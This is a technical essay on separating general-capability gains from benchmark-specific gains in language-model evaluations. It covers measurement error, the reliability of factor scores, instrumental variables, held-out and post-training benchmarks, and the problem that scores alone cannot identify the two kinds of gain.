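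Psychologists have long known that a test's reliability depends on who takes it. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis of a single self-esteem questionnaire whose reliability ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 across 34 samples. An analyst who applies a reliability from a public leaderboard to a set of fine-tunes makes the same mistake as a psychologist who uses the one in the test's manual.

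### Where the error comes from

Among the fine-tunes of one base model, a variance of 0.1 in g produces a standard deviation of 0.8 × √0.1 = 0.25 in a benchmark score, or about 5 percentage points if one unit is 20 points. Several common sources of measurement error produce about as much spread.

One source of measurement error is the small number of questions in many benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems has a standard error of 4 points. Some of this error cancels when every model answers the same questions, since an unusually hard set lowers all the scores. For the difference between two models, Wang puts the standard error at 6 points if the questions are treated as separate draws and 4 points if they are paired. Averaging over repeated answers to each question reduces it to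 1 or 2 points. Across many benchmarks and model pairs, Wang found that the randomness of a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. An analyst can reduce this noise by running the test again and averaging the results. Shortening a benchmark to save money increases the error. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that very small subsets of a benchmark do not reliably rank models that are less than 4 points apart on the full version.

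Rerunning the test cannot remove variation that arose in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tunes that used the same data, settings and number of steps and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. Scores varied between seeds by roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error implied by the benchmark's 1,000 questions. This variation is error if the seed affected performance on that benchmark only. If a seed makes a model better at everything, it adds true variation in g, which helps the analysis. Scores on a single benchmark are not enough to tell which of these happened.

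The prompt also adds error, as does the grader when another language model marks the answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) examines language models' ratings of how appropriately language learners expressed themselves. Repeated runs of the same grader with the same prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. But when differences between prompts and between graders also counted as error, the reliability of a single configuration was only 0.74. Spreading the ratings over several prompts and graders improved reliability most, and adding runs improved it least. If a benchmark suite relies on one grader, that grader's quirks affect all the scores, so the errors are no longer independent.

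Saturation also reduces reliability, by removing signal. Under the S-shaped formula in Epoch AI's index, a small gain in capability raises a score of 95% by only 19% as much as it raises a score of 50%. The random error from a fixed number of questions, however, is still 44% as large at 95% as at 50%. A score with little random error can therefore be a poor measure of g. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports a similar contrast among 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different data. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, barely fluctuated between training checkpoints, but they also barely differed between models. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had more noise and more signal.

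More questions, runs, seeds or prompts can reduce all of these sources of error, but not the lasting part of the error. If luck again accounts for 0.03 of the error variance, making each benchmark infinitely long would raise the reliability of the three-benchmark average only from 0.84 to 0.85.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same limit in tests of AI agents, which are models that work through multi-step tasks. Each agent uses a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and carries out the model's actions. They split the variation in scores on nine benchmarks into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds, benchmarks and their combinations. For ranking models, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10, mainly because each benchmark had been run with only two or three scaffolds. But spreading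 a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. An analyst who wants a better factor score should usually spend the budget on adding more kinds of benchmarks before making each one longer.

### Why more data makes it look like partial mediation

Larger samples usually reduce the effect of random error, but they don't remove the bias caused by measurement error. In *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Hayes, Allison and Alexander simulated mediation studies with 50 to 1,000 cases and found that ordinary regression was equally biased at every size. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals around the biased estimates, so the intervals missed the true effect more often.

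Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, show what this does to conclusions. They work in genetics, where researchers ask whether a genetic variant changes a trait by changing the activity of a particular gene. Three variables can be connected in several ways, and they simulated three of them:

- The variant affects the trait only through the gene (complete mediation).
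- The variant affects the gene and the trait separately.
- The variant affects the trait, which in turn affects the gene.

For each structure, the simulation generated 100,000 data sets with measurement error in all three variables. A standard statistical method that made no allowance for this error then selected the best-fitting structure. With 200 observations per data set, it selected the true structure 41% of the time and partial mediation, which was never true, about 38% of the time. With 5,000 observations, it selected partial mediation in up to 88% of cases. Even when the measured mediator correlated at 0.95 with the true one (a reliability of 0.90), the method correctly identified complete mediation in only 25% of the data sets with 5,000 observations.

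This is because complete mediation implies no relation at all between the cause and the outcome once the mediator is held constant. If the mediator is measured with any error, holding the measured version constant still lets the true mediator vary somewhat, so a relation remains. Partial mediation allows for any remaining relation, so it always fits. A large sample will reveal that complete mediation does not fit, though a small one may not.

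Real data showed a similar pattern. Gastonguay and colleagues studied mouse genes for which the same stretch of DNA influenced the gene's activity and the amount of its protein. Given the biology, most of these effects on the protein probably run through the gene's activity. In two populations of mice, the method classified the effect as completely mediated for only 5% and 16% of the genes, and as partially mediated for 35% and 46%. Some of the partial mediation may be real, but the researchers attribute much of it to error in measuring gene activity.

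Their results are somewhat less discouraging for benchmark studies, because an analyst knows exactly which models received the intervention. The method misidentifies a structure when the middle variable, the one that connects the other two, is measured with error. If the intervention affects g and a benchmark separately, the middle variable is the intervention itself, and the analysis is safe. In the mouse data, where the researchers knew the genotypes almost exactly, the method identified this structure 87% of the time. The analysis is at risk when the whole gain is general, because the middle variable is then g, which is estimated with error.

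In the general case of the running example, the false specific effect of 0.06 is too small for most studies to detect. A study would need about 1,900 models, half of them treated, to have a 50% chance of finding it significant at the usual threshold. Among fine-tunes of one base model, where reliability is 0.35, the false effect is 0.26, and about 110 models would be enough.

### Dividing by the reliability

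If the estimated general effect is r times the true effect, dividing the estimate by r corrects it. In the general case this gives 0.34 / 0.84 = 0.4, and subtracting that from the total effect leaves a specific effect of zero. Errors-in-variables regression makes the same correction by subtracting the error variance from the variance of F before computing the slope. In simulations by Hayes and colleagues, this removed the bias at every sample size, and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

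The formulas that correct mediation estimates for measurement error are fairly recent. In their review of the available corrections, Schuler and colleagues credit le Cessie and colleagues with a correction for direct effects and VanderWeele, Valeri and Ogburn (2012) with extending it to indirect effects. Few researchers use these corrections. Hayes and colleagues found 84 articles with a mediation analysis in *Psychological Science* between 2020 and 2025, and 82 of them did not adjust for measurement error.

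The correction is accurate only if the reliability used in it is accurate. Suppose an analyst finds a general effect of 0.14 among the fine-tunes and divides it by 0.84, the reliability from a leaderboard. The corrected effect is 0.17, still less than half of the true 0.4, but the analyst now believes the bias is gone. Small errors in the reliability also matter more when it is low. If the true reliability is 0.35, estimates of 0.25 and 0.45 give general effects of 0.56 and 0.31.

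The analyst also needs the right kind of reliability. Correlating scores from two runs of a benchmark shows how much luck affects them, but it counts a model's lasting strength on that benchmark as true signal. With Ilić and Gignac's reliability of 0.97, the correction would move the general effect from 0.34 to 0.35. The relevant figure is how well different benchmarks agree about the models within an arm, which gives the correct 0.84 in the running example. Two legitimate definitions of reliability can give very different figures. On Hardy and colleagues' leaderboards, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models.

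Dividing by r increases both the estimate and its uncertainty, nearly threefold when r is 0.35. Schuler and colleagues note that an uncorrected estimate is more precise and can sometimes be the better choice for testing whether a mediated effect exists. That is reasonable for an analyst who only wants to know whether an intervention had any general effect, but it does not help with estimating the share mediated, which depends on the size of the effect. When the reliability is uncertain, Hayes and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values.

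### Using one set of benchmarks as an instrument for another

The other main correction does not require a reliability figure. It uses an instrument, which here means a second measure of g whose errors have nothing to do with the errors in the first. Let F be the average of benchmarks 2 and 3, and let benchmark 4 be the instrument, Z. The procedure has two steps:

1. Regress F on Z and T, and compute each model's predicted F.
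2. Regress benchmark 1 on the predicted F and T.

The prediction keeps only the part of F that varies together with benchmark 4. Since the two have nothing in common within an arm except g, the errors in benchmarks 2 and 3 drop out. The resulting slope is a ratio of two covariances within arms:

$$\hat b_{\text{IV}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y_1, Z)}{\text{Cov}(F, Z)} = \frac{0.64}{0.64} = 1$$

Multiplying the corrected coefficient on F by the rise in F, 0.4, recovers the true general effect of 0.4. Ordinary regression on the same F, which has a reliability of 0.78, would give an effect of 0.31.

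Geneticists use inherited variants as instruments in a method called Mendelian randomisation. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which error in the mediator made ordinary regression underestimate the mediated effect, while the instrumental estimates showed little bias. The instrumental estimates became biased when the instruments were only weakly related to what they were meant to predict. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic in the first step should be above 10. In the running example, about a dozen models would be enough to reach that threshold, but it would take roughly 250 among fine-tunes of one base model, where benchmarks hardly correlate.

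Goldsmith, Chalder and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, say that instruments are rarely available in clinical trials, but they mean instruments that also deal with hidden causes of both the mediator and the outcome. A second set of benchmarks is easy to find but does not deal with those hidden causes. In the earlier example with release dates, newer models have both higher g and more leaked questions from benchmark 1. Using the second set as an instrument there removes the measurement error but gives 0.47, the same wrong answer the analyst would get by observing g directly.

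The instrument also has to be chosen with care, because it is the benchmark that most needs to differ from all the others. If benchmarks 3 and 4 both test mathematics, their errors will be correlated, and a covariance of 0.1 between those errors lowers the estimated general effect from 0.40 to 0.37. If the errors of benchmarks 4 and 1 have that covariance instead, the estimate rises to 0.46. Overlap between F and benchmark 1 does not bias the instrumental-variable slope, although it would bias an ordinary regression upwards.

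## Building the factor from held-out benchmarks

Leaving each benchmark out of the factor score used to explain it gives each benchmark its own predictor, so the specific effects no longer have to cancel. But the score and the benchmark can still share other things, such as a subject, an answer format or a leak in one of the benchmarks that stayed in. Stricter designs remove more of these links but usually reduce reliability or precision.

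### Leaving out one benchmark

In the leaked-benchmark case, leaving out benchmark 1 gives the right answer for that benchmark, but the estimates for the other three are wrong. To explain benchmark 2, the analyst averages benchmarks 1, 3 and 4, and the leak raises that average by 0.4 / 3 = 0.13. Multiplied by the slope of 0.84, this gives a false general effect of 0.11. Benchmark 2 did not change, so the analyst also reports a false specific effect of −0.11. With all four benchmarks in the score, that effect was −0.10, so leaving out benchmark 2 made its estimate slightly worse.

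If the analyst leaves out each benchmark in turn and adds up the results, a weaker version of the adding-up problem returns. Write $\tau_j$ for the total gain on benchmark $j$, $k$ for the number of benchmarks and $b$ for the slope, which is the same for every benchmark in the running example. The estimated general effect on benchmark $j$ is $b$ times the average gain on the others. Summed over all benchmarks, each gain appears $k-1$ times and gets divided by $k-1$:

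$$\sum_j b \cdot \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \tau_i = b \sum_i \tau_i$$

The share mediated across all the benchmarks together is therefore $b$, or 84%, whether the intervention raised general capability or leaked one test. This is exact only when the benchmarks are interchangeable, but an analyst who averages leave-one-out results may learn little beyond the reliability of the factor score. The estimate for a single benchmark is informative, provided the intervention had no specific effect on the benchmarks in the score.

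Kearns ran the largest test of leave-one-out scores on language models, using results for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. For each subtask, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.47 with principal components as the capability estimates and 3.56 with the number of parameters as the only predictor. Both errors were measured on a transformed scale that straightens the S-shaped relation between capability and score. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a good deal of information about a new task that model size does not.

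Kearns's own method, a factor model that allows for measurement error and includes model size, had an average error of 1.16. This was lower than the error for principal components, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. These results are not a mediation analysis, since no intervention separates the models into arms. They show that a held-out score can predict a benchmark score, which the second regression requires, but not that a gain in one causes a gain in the other.

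Leaving out a subtask also left similar subtasks in. "Penguins in a table" and "Reasoning about colored objects" both require recalling attributes from a structured list, and scores on the two correlate at 0.93. At the other extreme, "Sports understanding" and "Web of lies" correlate at 0.11. "Penguins in a table" was the easiest of the 19 subtasks to predict with both methods that used other subtasks. If a fine-tuning stage trained models on such lists, scores on both subtasks would rise, and a leave-one-out analysis would count part of the gain as general.

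### Leaving out the whole domain

The obvious repair is to leave out everything that tests the same skill. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this for arithmetic. They computed principal components for 77 base models from 21 families, using eight benchmarks:

- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects
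- ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test school science and everyday reasoning
- GSM8K, for arithmetic word problems
- HumanEval, for programming
- TruthfulQA, for common misconceptions
- XWinograd, for reasoning in several languages

The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The researchers then used these three components to predict performance on other tasks. They left GSM8K out of the components when the outcome was GSM8K itself, and also when it was subtraction or multiplication, since GSM8K may already cover those skills. For the other tasks, they used all eight benchmarks.

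Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 in the running example both test mathematics, and a fine-tuning stage drills models on typical test problems, which adds 0.4 to each score without changing g. If the analyst leaves only benchmark 1 out of the factor score, the drilling still raises that score through benchmark 2, and the analysis wrongly attributes 28% of the gain on benchmark 1 to g. If the analyst leaves out both, the analysis correctly attributes none of the gain to g.

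Leaving out the domain also removes any narrower skill that the two benchmarks share within an arm, which would otherwise steepen the slope. However, the score then uses fewer benchmarks and is less reliable. In the general case, an analyst who built the score from only benchmarks 3 and 4 would find a general effect of 0.31 instead of 0.4.

Benchmarks from different subjects can still have a great deal in common. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) showed this with 56 base models. The researchers use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings training closer to the tests, such as including question-and-answer data in pretraining. They regard this as legitimate or at least unavoidable, unlike leaking the test questions. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher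 on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, both gaps shrank to half a point.

Their results for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are the most relevant to held-out designs. The usual scoring method for these two benchmarks compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each possible answer, and under this method the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and had the models pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. When they made the opposite change to MMLU, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to less than 1. The newer models were apparently better at multiple choice without knowing much more.

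The comparison between old and new models is observational, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both groups further on the same data removed the difference.

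Even if an analyst explaining a gain on ARC-Challenge left out every science benchmark, a gain in multiple-choice skill would still enter the factor score through MMLU and any other multiple-choice test. The domain left out therefore has to include everything the intervention might have trained together, which can be a format as well as a subject.

The table gives a worked example for benchmark 1. Benchmarks 1 and 2 test mathematics, and benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 are multiple choice. Each kind of practice adds 0.4 to the scores it affects. The last four columns give the estimated share mediated under each choice of factor score.

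| What the intervention did | True share mediated | Score from all four | Score from 2, 3 and 4 | Score from 3 and 4 | Score from 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked benchmark 1 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drilled mathematics tests | 0% | 50% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Drilled multiple choice | 0% | 75% | 56% | 39% | 0% |
| Raised g | 100% | 100% | 84% | 78% | 64% |

Each column to the right protects against a broader kind of practice but gives a worse answer when the gain really is general. An analyst with four benchmarks can leave out very few, while one with 20 or 30 should be able to leave out a subject and a format and still have a reliable score.

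Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions before testing it, which changes the models instead of the score. For multiple choice, they used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, and training on them took little compute compared with pretraining. Afterward, the newer models' leads on the multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag fell to about 1 point. In a mediation study, the analyst would fine-tune both arms this way. This should remove most of the false general effect from format practice, but it also removes the specific effect of that practice, so the analyst would have to measure that effect in a second analysis without the extra fine-tuning. The method also requires access to the models' weights.

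### Fixing two sets in advance

Leave-one-out and leave-domain-out designs compute a new factor score for each outcome, so "general capability" means something slightly different each time. An analyst can also try several definitions of a domain and keep the one that gives the result they prefer. Analysts can avoid both problems by fixing one set of benchmarks to measure the general factor and another to serve as outcomes before seeing any effects.

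Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used a design like this to ask whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. Their capability score is the first principal component of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. No safety benchmark entered it. The component explained 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models. Among the chat models, they found these rank correlations with the capability score, with each benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

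| Outcome benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

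Most of these figures are higher than the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks. That comparison slightly overstates how well the safety benchmarks measure capability, because an average of 12 tests contains less noise than a single test and so correlates better with anything related to it. Even so, scores on several of the safety benchmarks clearly follow the general factor.

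The worry behind the study is about mediation. A developer might train a more capable model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and advertise the gain as progress on safety. But correlations across models do not show what produced a particular gain. Fine-tuning on the answers to TruthfulQA, for example, would raise the score without changing capability, even if the two correlate strongly on a leaderboard. To learn how a gain came about, an analyst would need treated and untreated models and the two regressions, with Ren and colleagues' score in place of g.

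Two lists of benchmarks can also overlap in content when they have no names in common. GPQA is not part of the capability score, but MMLU and MedQA are, and all three test expert knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In one part of the study, the researchers compared models' accuracy on MMLU with two measures of how well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy, all calculated from the same answers. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, largely because accuracy is part of what it measures. The other measure, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, correlated at only 0.20.

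Researchers also disagree about which benchmarks should be used to estimate general capability and which should be treated as outcomes. Ren and colleagues treat TruthfulQA as an outcome, while Ruan and colleagues use it to estimate general capability. With Ruan and colleagues' components, an intervention that affected only TruthfulQA would appear to have a general effect on every other benchmark.

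The main weakness of a fixed measurement set is that one contaminated benchmark in it biases every estimate. Suppose that, in the running example, benchmarks 3 and 4 measure the factor and benchmarks 1 and 2 are the outcomes. If benchmark 1 leaks, the analyst correctly finds a specific effect of 0.4 on benchmark 1 and none on benchmark 2. But if benchmark 3 leaks, the factor score rises by 0.2, and the analyst finds a false general effect of 0.16 and a false specific effect of −0.16 on each outcome.

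The analyst also has to measure the factor with the intervention in place. Ruan and colleagues compared GSM8K scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before the answer. They predicted both results from a single set of component scores for each model, which suited their goal of forecasting how much the technique would help stronger models. But an analyst who used those component scores for mediation would find no general effect, because they are the same with and without the prompt.

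### A school trial with separate tests

*Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) separated the mediator from the outcome by subject and by time. It reanalyzed a trial that randomly assigned 30 schools to a reading programme or to ordinary teaching. The programme built vocabulary and background knowledge through science and social studies. Treated schools received it in grades 1 to 3, while the others received only the grade 3 materials. Surprisingly, the treated children also did better in mathematics.

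To find out why the programme raised mathematics scores, Gilbert and Kim used five grade 3 reading tests as the mediator and two grade 4 mathematics tests as the outcome, with 2,073 students. The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.143 standard deviations, and reading mediated about half of that effect (0.071).

Students took the reading test in grade 3 and the mathematics test in grade 4, so better mathematics scores cannot have caused the better reading scores, but both could have a common cause. Gilbert and Kim name general intelligence as a candidate and note that their estimate may be an upper bound. They controlled for reading and mathematics scores from before the programme. When they also controlled for grade 3 mathematics, the effect through reading fell to 0.04, a little over a quarter of the total. That figure may be too low, because the programme had already raised mathematics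 scores by grade 3 and the extra control could remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

They also calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to make the link between reading and mathematics statistically insignificant. It would have to correlate at 0.34 with both, beyond everything they had controlled for. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.37 between school performance and executive function, the set of skills people use to plan and control attention. The earlier test scores would already reflect some of that, so the result is moderately robust.

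The programme's designers wrote three of the five reading tests, and their vocabulary test contained words that the programme taught, much like a partly leaked benchmark. When Gilbert and Kim split the tests into two mediators, the programme had a larger effect on the designers' tests (0.15) than on the two state tests (0.11), but only the state tests provided a significant path to mathematics. Gilbert and Kim call this analysis exploratory, and the two groups of tests overlap too much to separate cleanly. The result still suggests that a test close to the intervention can show a larger gain but explain less of the effect on other outcomes.

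An analyst studying language models can copy this design's separation of subjects and its preference for tests that the intervention's designers did not write. Running the outcome benchmark a month later adds nothing, because a finished model does not change between benchmarks the way a child keeps learning between grade 3 and grade 4.

### Benchmarks written after training ended

If the analyst builds the factor score from benchmarks written after the models' training data was collected, leaked questions cannot raise it. The outcome benchmark can be older. If its questions leaked, the analyst wants to detect the resulting gain and count it as specific to that benchmark, and can do so by using the clean factor score in the regression.

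It helps to use a newly written version of the outcome benchmark as a second outcome. In the leaked-benchmark case, scores would rise by 0.4 on the old version of benchmark 1 but not on the new one, which suggests that the models memorized answers. If both scores rose by 0.4 while the factor score stayed flat, the models would have learned something that carries over to new questions of the same kind, such as a narrow skill or the format.

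Practice on similar questions still helps a model when a benchmark's questions are new. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models led on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in one format but not in another, even though the underlying questions were the same. Memorization does not explain this well, and a new multiple-choice benchmark would presumably have favoured the same models. The new benchmarks should therefore differ from the training data in subject and format as well as in their questions.

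Researchers who publish their prediction formulas before testing them on new models cannot adjust the method to fit the results. Ruan and colleagues published theirs in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 405B. But the benchmarks were already public when developers trained those models, so the test does not guard against leaks into the training data.

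### Model size in every held-out score

No choice of benchmarks removes the influence of model size, because larger models tend to do better on almost all of them. Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety benchmarks with training compute, which grows with model size and the amount of training data. These correlations were nearly the same as those with the capability score. MT-Bench correlated at 0.80 with compute and 0.79 with the capability score, ETHICS at 0.82 with both, and QuALITY at 0.92 with compute and 0.89 with the capability score.

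Kearns argues that the general factor in such data is best explained as a proxy for size, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Controlling for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the shared variation remained. Kearns also reports that the dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, was replaced by two factors with 41% and 36% in a model that included size. But that model also transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped relation. With the same transformation and without size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, so the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

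Model size can still distort a mediation estimate. The slope on the factor score comes from differences between models in the same arm. If those models range from one billion to 70 billion parameters, the slope mostly reflects how the benchmark score changes with size. The analyst then applies that slope to a gain that came from better training. Suppose that when size raises the factor score by one unit, the benchmark score rises by 0.8, but when training raises it by one unit, the benchmark score rises by only 0.4. The estimated general effect could then be up to twice the true one.

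Adding the logarithm of model size to both regressions deals with this, because the slope then comes from comparing models of similar size. It also makes the factor score less reliable. If the correlation between benchmarks in the running example fell from 0.64 to 0.48, as it did in Kearns's data, the reliability of a three-benchmark average would drop from 0.84 to 0.73. Fine-tunes of a single base model are all the same size, so size cannot confound the slope.

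### Weights from one set of models, effects from another

All of these designs keep benchmarks separate, but the weights in the factor score may still come from the models whose gains the analyst wants to explain. In a four-person example from Egami and colleagues, the answers cover two topics when persons 1 and 2 are treated and four topics when persons 1 and 3 are treated. Person 1 gives the same answer in both cases, but the researcher measures it on a different scale.

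Without a fixed scale, it is unclear what the "average effect" is an average of, and statements about an estimate's bias or precision are meaningless unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

An analyst who has not fixed the weights in advance can split the models at random, then estimate the weights on one half and the effects on the other. Egami and colleagues insist that the analyst use the second half only once. This applies to preparatory steps too, so the means and standard deviations for rescaling must also come from the first half.

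The split also protects against overfitting. An analyst who tries ten combinations of benchmarks and keeps the one with the largest general effect is partly selecting for luck, which should not carry over from the first half to the second. When a few benchmarks have almost equal weights, as in Krakauer's data, this protection probably matters more than the protection against shifting weights.

Egami and colleagues' experiments on attitudes to immigration show how strict their rule is. In the second experiment, they sorted 1,000 people's answers into topics and labelled the topics using the first half of the sample. Some labels did not fit the answers in the second half. Correcting them then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so the researchers ran a third experiment with another 1,000 people.

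Splitting the models in half makes standard errors about 41% larger. In the running example, an analyst with 200 models could estimate the total effect on a benchmark with a standard error of 0.14, but after an even split it would be 0.20, half the size of the effect.

Analysts of language models can often avoid this drawback. Egami and colleagues allow the first sample to include unrepresentative cases, as long as they are similar enough to yield a useful measure. The weights could therefore come from a public leaderboard, and every model in the experiment could be used to estimate effects. If the analyst instead splits a single collection of models, each model family should stay on one side of the split, because two fine-tunes of the same base model share many strengths and weaknesses and are not really separate samples.

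The two prediction studies split their models at different stages. Ruan and colleagues fitted all their preparatory steps on 47 weaker models and then applied them to 30 stronger ones. Kearns estimated capabilities from all 4,395 models and split the sample only for the regression, which is a somewhat easier test.

Splitting the models does not correct for a leaked benchmark in the score. Suppose an analyst takes the weights for benchmarks 1, 3 and 4 from a leaderboard and gets one third for each. The treated models' inflated results on benchmark 1 still go into the score, and the false general effect on benchmark 2 is still 0.11. To avoid this error, the analyst has to know which benchmarks the intervention affected only through g or not at all.

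## Why scores alone cannot separate general from specific gains

An analyst cannot separate general from specific gains using scores alone. Even if the analyst knew every loading exactly and could test unlimited models, many combinations of general and specific effects would produce the same data. To choose between them, the analyst has to assume something about the specific effects, and the estimated share of the gain mediated by the general factor can depend entirely on that assumption.

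### One unknown too many

An experiment with $p$ benchmarks measures $p$ total effects, each the sum of a general and a specific effect:

$$\tau_j = \lambda_j a + d_j$$

With known loadings, the unknowns are $a$ and the $p$ specific effects. That makes $p + 1$ unknowns and only $p$ equations. Given one solution, adding any number $c$ to $a$ and subtracting $c\lambda_j$ from each specific effect gives another:

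$$\lambda_j (a + c) + (d_j - c\lambda_j) = \lambda_j a + d_j$$

The rest of the data does not help. The variances and correlations within each arm depend on the loadings, the spread of g and the errors, and the shift leaves all of these alone. In the general case of the running example, where every benchmark gains 0.4, each row of this table fits the scores equally well:

| Effect on g (a) | Specific effect on each benchmark | Gain on each benchmark | Share mediated |
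|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 200% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |

More models would measure the gain of 0.4 more precisely but would not help choose between the rows. A fifth benchmark would add an equation, but also another unknown, its own specific effect. If scores on that benchmark did not improve at all, the intervention may have leaked questions from the first four benchmarks, or it may have raised g and damaged performance on the fifth. The scores fit both explanations. Most people would believe the first, especially if the fifth benchmark was written after training ended, but they would be relying on what they know about the benchmark.

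Researchers who compare groups of people on questionnaires have the same problem, and Wallin and Huang (2026) make it central to their review of the field, *Differential Item Functioning*. A higher average level of the trait in one group produces the same answers as a matching shift in every question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that this shift is the only ambiguity in their model when there are at least three questions and the groups are large. The ambiguity amounts to one unknown number, so one correct assumption is enough to resolve it.

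Scores do show how the specific effects differ from each other. Dividing each gain by its loading gives

$$\frac{\tau_j}{\lambda_j} = a + \frac{d_j}{\lambda_j}$$

In the leaked-benchmark case these ratios are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The difference of 0.5 means the intervention affected benchmark 1 differently from the others, but it doesn't show whether benchmark 1 had a specific gain or the other three had specific losses that hid a rise in g. Equal ratios would not rule out a leak either, because a leak that affected all the benchmarks equally would also produce them.

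Each assumption below amounts to a rule for determining $a$ from the ratios. The table applies these rules to three patterns of gains, with every leak adding 0.4 as before.

| Assumption | Estimated a: only benchmark 1 leaked (truth: 0) | Estimated a: benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 leaked (truth: 0) | Estimated a: all four gain 0.4 (truth: 0.5 if general, 0 if leaked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 4 has no specific effect | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
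| Benchmark 1 has no specific effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most benchmarks have no specific effect | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As few specific effects as possible | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Specific effects average zero | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| No specific effect is negative | 0 or less | 0 or less | 0.5 or less |

### One anchor benchmark

An anchor benchmark is one that the analyst assumes the intervention does not specifically affect, so its ratio equals $a$. Using benchmark 2 as the anchor gives the correct answer in the leaked-benchmark case, where $a$ is 0 and benchmark 1 has a specific effect of 0.4. If the analyst uses benchmark 1 instead, $a$ is 0.5, the share mediated on benchmark 1 is 100%, and the three clean benchmarks each appear to have a specific effect of −0.4.

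Wallin and Huang give a similar example with five questions. Three work the same way in both groups, and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8. If the researcher uses the question with the 0.8 bias as the anchor, the analysis treats that question as fair. The three fair questions then seem biased by 0.8 in the opposite direction, and the estimated gap between the groups is too large by 0.8. The model fits the data no worse than it would with a fair anchor.

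An anchor also has to depend on g. A benchmark with a loading near zero provides almost no information about $a$, even if the intervention has no specific effect on it. If the intervention does have a small specific effect $d_k$ on an anchor, the estimate of $a$ is off by $d_k / \lambda_k$. For example, an analyst studying a mathematics fine-tune might choose a history benchmark with a loading of 0.8 as the anchor because history seems unrelated to mathematics. If the fine-tune made models forget some history and lowered that score by 0.1, the estimate of $a$ would be 0.125 too low, and every other benchmark would seem to have a specific gain.

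Several anchors allow a partial check, because a single value of $a$ has to fit them all. If two anchors have clearly different ratios, at least one is bad. If they agree, both may be good, or the intervention may have affected both in the same way, which is likely if they share a format. More anchors also make the estimate more precise, but they increase the risk of including a bad one. The counterpart in genetics is a negative control, an outcome that researchers know the variable of interest does not affect directly. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2015) describes a method that uses negative controls and reaches full precision only if their number keeps growing.

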